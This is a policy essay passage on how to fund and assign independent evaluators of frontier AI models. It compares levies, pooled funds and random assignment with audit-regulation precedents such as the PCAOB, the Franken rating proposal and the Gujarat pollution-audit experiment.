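Listed companies must pay a levy, in proportion to their market value, that funds most of the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The regulator's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. An audit firm may not give a clean opinion to a company whose fee is overdue, so a company that wants to keep selling shares has to pay. Light dues were collected in much the same way, by tying payment to something the payer needed.

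But the levy pays only for inspecting the auditors, whom companies still hire and pay. It funds re-checks like Gujarat's, but the system has no random assignment or central pool. Brundage and colleagues have this regulator in mind when they call for an "auditor of auditors" for AI. A levy for such inspections could be much smaller than one that paid for every evaluation. If developers spent $500 million a year on outside evaluation and inspectors repeated a tenth of the work, the levy would need to raise about $50 million.

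In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board made up mostly of investors pick the agency that gave each new structured security its first credit rating. The issuer would still have paid for that rating, and could have bought more from any agency it liked. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The Commission published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but never set up the board.

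| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Ran for two years |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers, by capital spending | Proposed |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Proposed |
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions | Not specified | Not specified | Early use of AEF-1 |
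| Audit regulator's fee | The audited company | The company for the audit, a levy for inspections | In force |
| Assigned credit raters | A board made up mostly of investors | The issuer | Never used |

Unlike the other proposals, Franken's plan would have let investors compare the assigned agency's rating with any that the issuer had bought elsewhere, much as Egan-Jones's ratings made S&P's leniency easier to see. A similar scheme for AI could assign one evaluator to each model and let the developer hire as many others as it wanted. Developers would keep the specialists they trust, and readers could compare a lenient report with an independent one.

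### Developers that stay out

A developer will join a voluntary fund if membership is worth more to it than the fee. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which developers opt in to verification to earn "a trusted signal" and clearer legal standing. A verifier can withhold both from developers that don't opt in. But non-members would also benefit if the fund's reports reassured the public about AI in general or persuaded Congress that stricter rules were unnecessary.

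Developers would also rather pick their own evaluator than have one assigned. Unless customers can tell the difference, a developer could stay out of the fund, hire a more agreeable evaluator and still advertise an "independent safety evaluation." The White House accord would allow this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess the companies or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

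An opt-in scheme has no penalty for staying out, and the developers that most need a strict evaluator have the most reason to do so. Gujarat had this problem even though its audits were compulsory. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of plants in the study sent in no report, although the regulator could close them for it. Assigning auditors at random did not change that rate. Some of the plants that sent nothing claimed to be exempt and others had closed, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were avoiding the audit.

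### Who would control the fund?

If developers can leave a fund, they can pressure it by threatening to leave. Suppose six members pay $100 million, $90 million, $60 million, $20 million, $15 million and $15 million a year. If the largest one left, the fund would lose a third of its income, so its managers might hesitate to send that developer a strict evaluator. The fund would then have the conflict of interest instead of the evaluator. Members could reduce this conflict by signing five-year contracts, which courts would enforce like any others.

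An evaluator that quarrels with one developer can currently work for the others, but if a single fund paid for everything, losing the fund's support could force an evaluator to close. The fund would therefore need published rules for removing an evaluator from its list, and some evaluators should probably keep other sources of money, as METR does.

Developers that no longer chose the evaluator could still influence what it tested. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to approve evaluation methods with advice from industry, universities and non-profits. They also suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Developers know enough about testing to give useful advice, but they would gain if the approved list favoured tests that their models already pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed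 system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, and a respectable fund that approved undemanding tests would be an example.

The American audit regulator's experience shows that a levy doesn't end this kind of influence. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect, with help from people who had left the regulator for KPMG or hoped to. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. The regulator's guaranteed income had not stopped its employees from wanting better-paid jobs at the firms they inspected, and AI companies can offer evaluators far more than audit firms pay. The regulator also depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the Securities and Exchange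 Commission, though the Senate dropped that part.

Competition law would restrict what a voluntary fund could do. Competitors that agree on the price they will all pay a supplier can break the law, just as they can by fixing the price of their own products. If six developers also agreed that none would release a model until the fund had tested it, a court might treat this as a conspiracy to delay new products. The fund's testing schedule could also reveal when a rival planned a release. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, as the Meridian Institute at first did for the Frontier Model Forum's smaller AI Safety Fund. This would keep prices and release dates from the developers, but it might not protect an agreement to hold back untested models. Congress could remove most of the legal risk by imposing the levy and the test, because developers would then be obeying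 a law instead of making an agreement with their competitors.

### Matching evaluators to models

Gujarat's researchers could assign auditors at random because any certified firm could measure soot. AI evaluators are more specialised. Apollo Research mainly studies deception by models and SecureBio studies biological risks, so giving either the other's work would waste its skills. A fund could choose at random among the specialists in each field, but some fields have only two or three, so a developer could guess fairly well which one it would get.

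New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. If learning takes six weeks of a twelve-week evaluation, a developer that gets a new evaluator every time loses half of each evaluation to it. If the same evaluator stays for three evaluations, learning takes a sixth of the total time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial audits. Koivula and Tlaie would let an evaluator stay with one company for a fixed period and then rotate, as auditors of listed British companies must.

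Rotation does little on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with a client when nearly a third of readings falsely showed compliance. If the company picks the replacement, an auditor about to leave one client still has a reason to seem lenient to the next. Rotation is more useful when someone else chooses the evaluator, because it then keeps the evaluator and the developer's staff from growing too close.

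Random assignment also removes a reason to do good work, because a careful evaluator gets no more assignments than a careless one. The Gujarat experiment made up for this with re-checks and the accuracy bonus. An AI fund could give more work to evaluators whose results held up when re-checked, but each would complete only a few evaluations a year, so one lucky or unlucky result could decide who got the work.

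Developers will want some say in who evaluates their models, for security reasons. Someone examining an unreleased model may see secrets worth billions of dollars, and a developer could reasonably refuse a person who had just accepted a job with a rival. But if a developer can reject one of three qualified evaluators without giving a reason, it will reject the strictest. A fund could require a written reason for each objection and let someone outside the company decide whether the reason is good enough.

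### Access and compulsion

Even if its salaries are guaranteed, an evaluator still needs access to the developer's model. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely have more than a few weeks for an assessment, and often only days. The developer may also tightly limit how many questions they can send, or temporarily substitute a weaker model to cope with heavy demand. A developer could pay its share of the fund and still make a strict evaluator's work much harder without refusing to cooperate.

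Plants in Gujarat had a milder form of this power. Even under the new system, auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Only the re-checkers came unannounced. The AI equivalent of an unannounced visit would be a right to test a model, or to inspect the logs of its internal use, without giving the developer time to prepare.

The Forum's signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own senior risk staff, except to customers' confidential data. A fund could make this access a condition of membership and publish every refusal, but its harshest penalty would be to expel the developer, which would then have no assigned evaluator. European law carries fines, and according to Fortune (2026), the Code of Practice for complying with it says makers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free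 access for testing.

Without new laws, willing developers could pay evaluators several years in advance, keep frozen copies of their models for re-checks, and let an outside body assign one evaluator alongside those they hire. The first few developers could start a joint fund if competition lawyers approved its rules. But only a law can force a developer that prefers to free ride to pay, or to admit an evaluator it would have rejected. Most English lighthouse owners likewise needed compulsory tolls to collect from ships that would otherwise have free ridden.

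CalMatters reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. Making audits compulsory will not by itself make them independent, because Gujarat's old audits were compulsory and still lacked independence. The new Illinois law also lets developers choose their auditors. Illinois legislators could come much closer to the Gujarat reforms by having the state assign auditors from an approved list at a set fee, and by charging developers a little extra for surprise re-checks.
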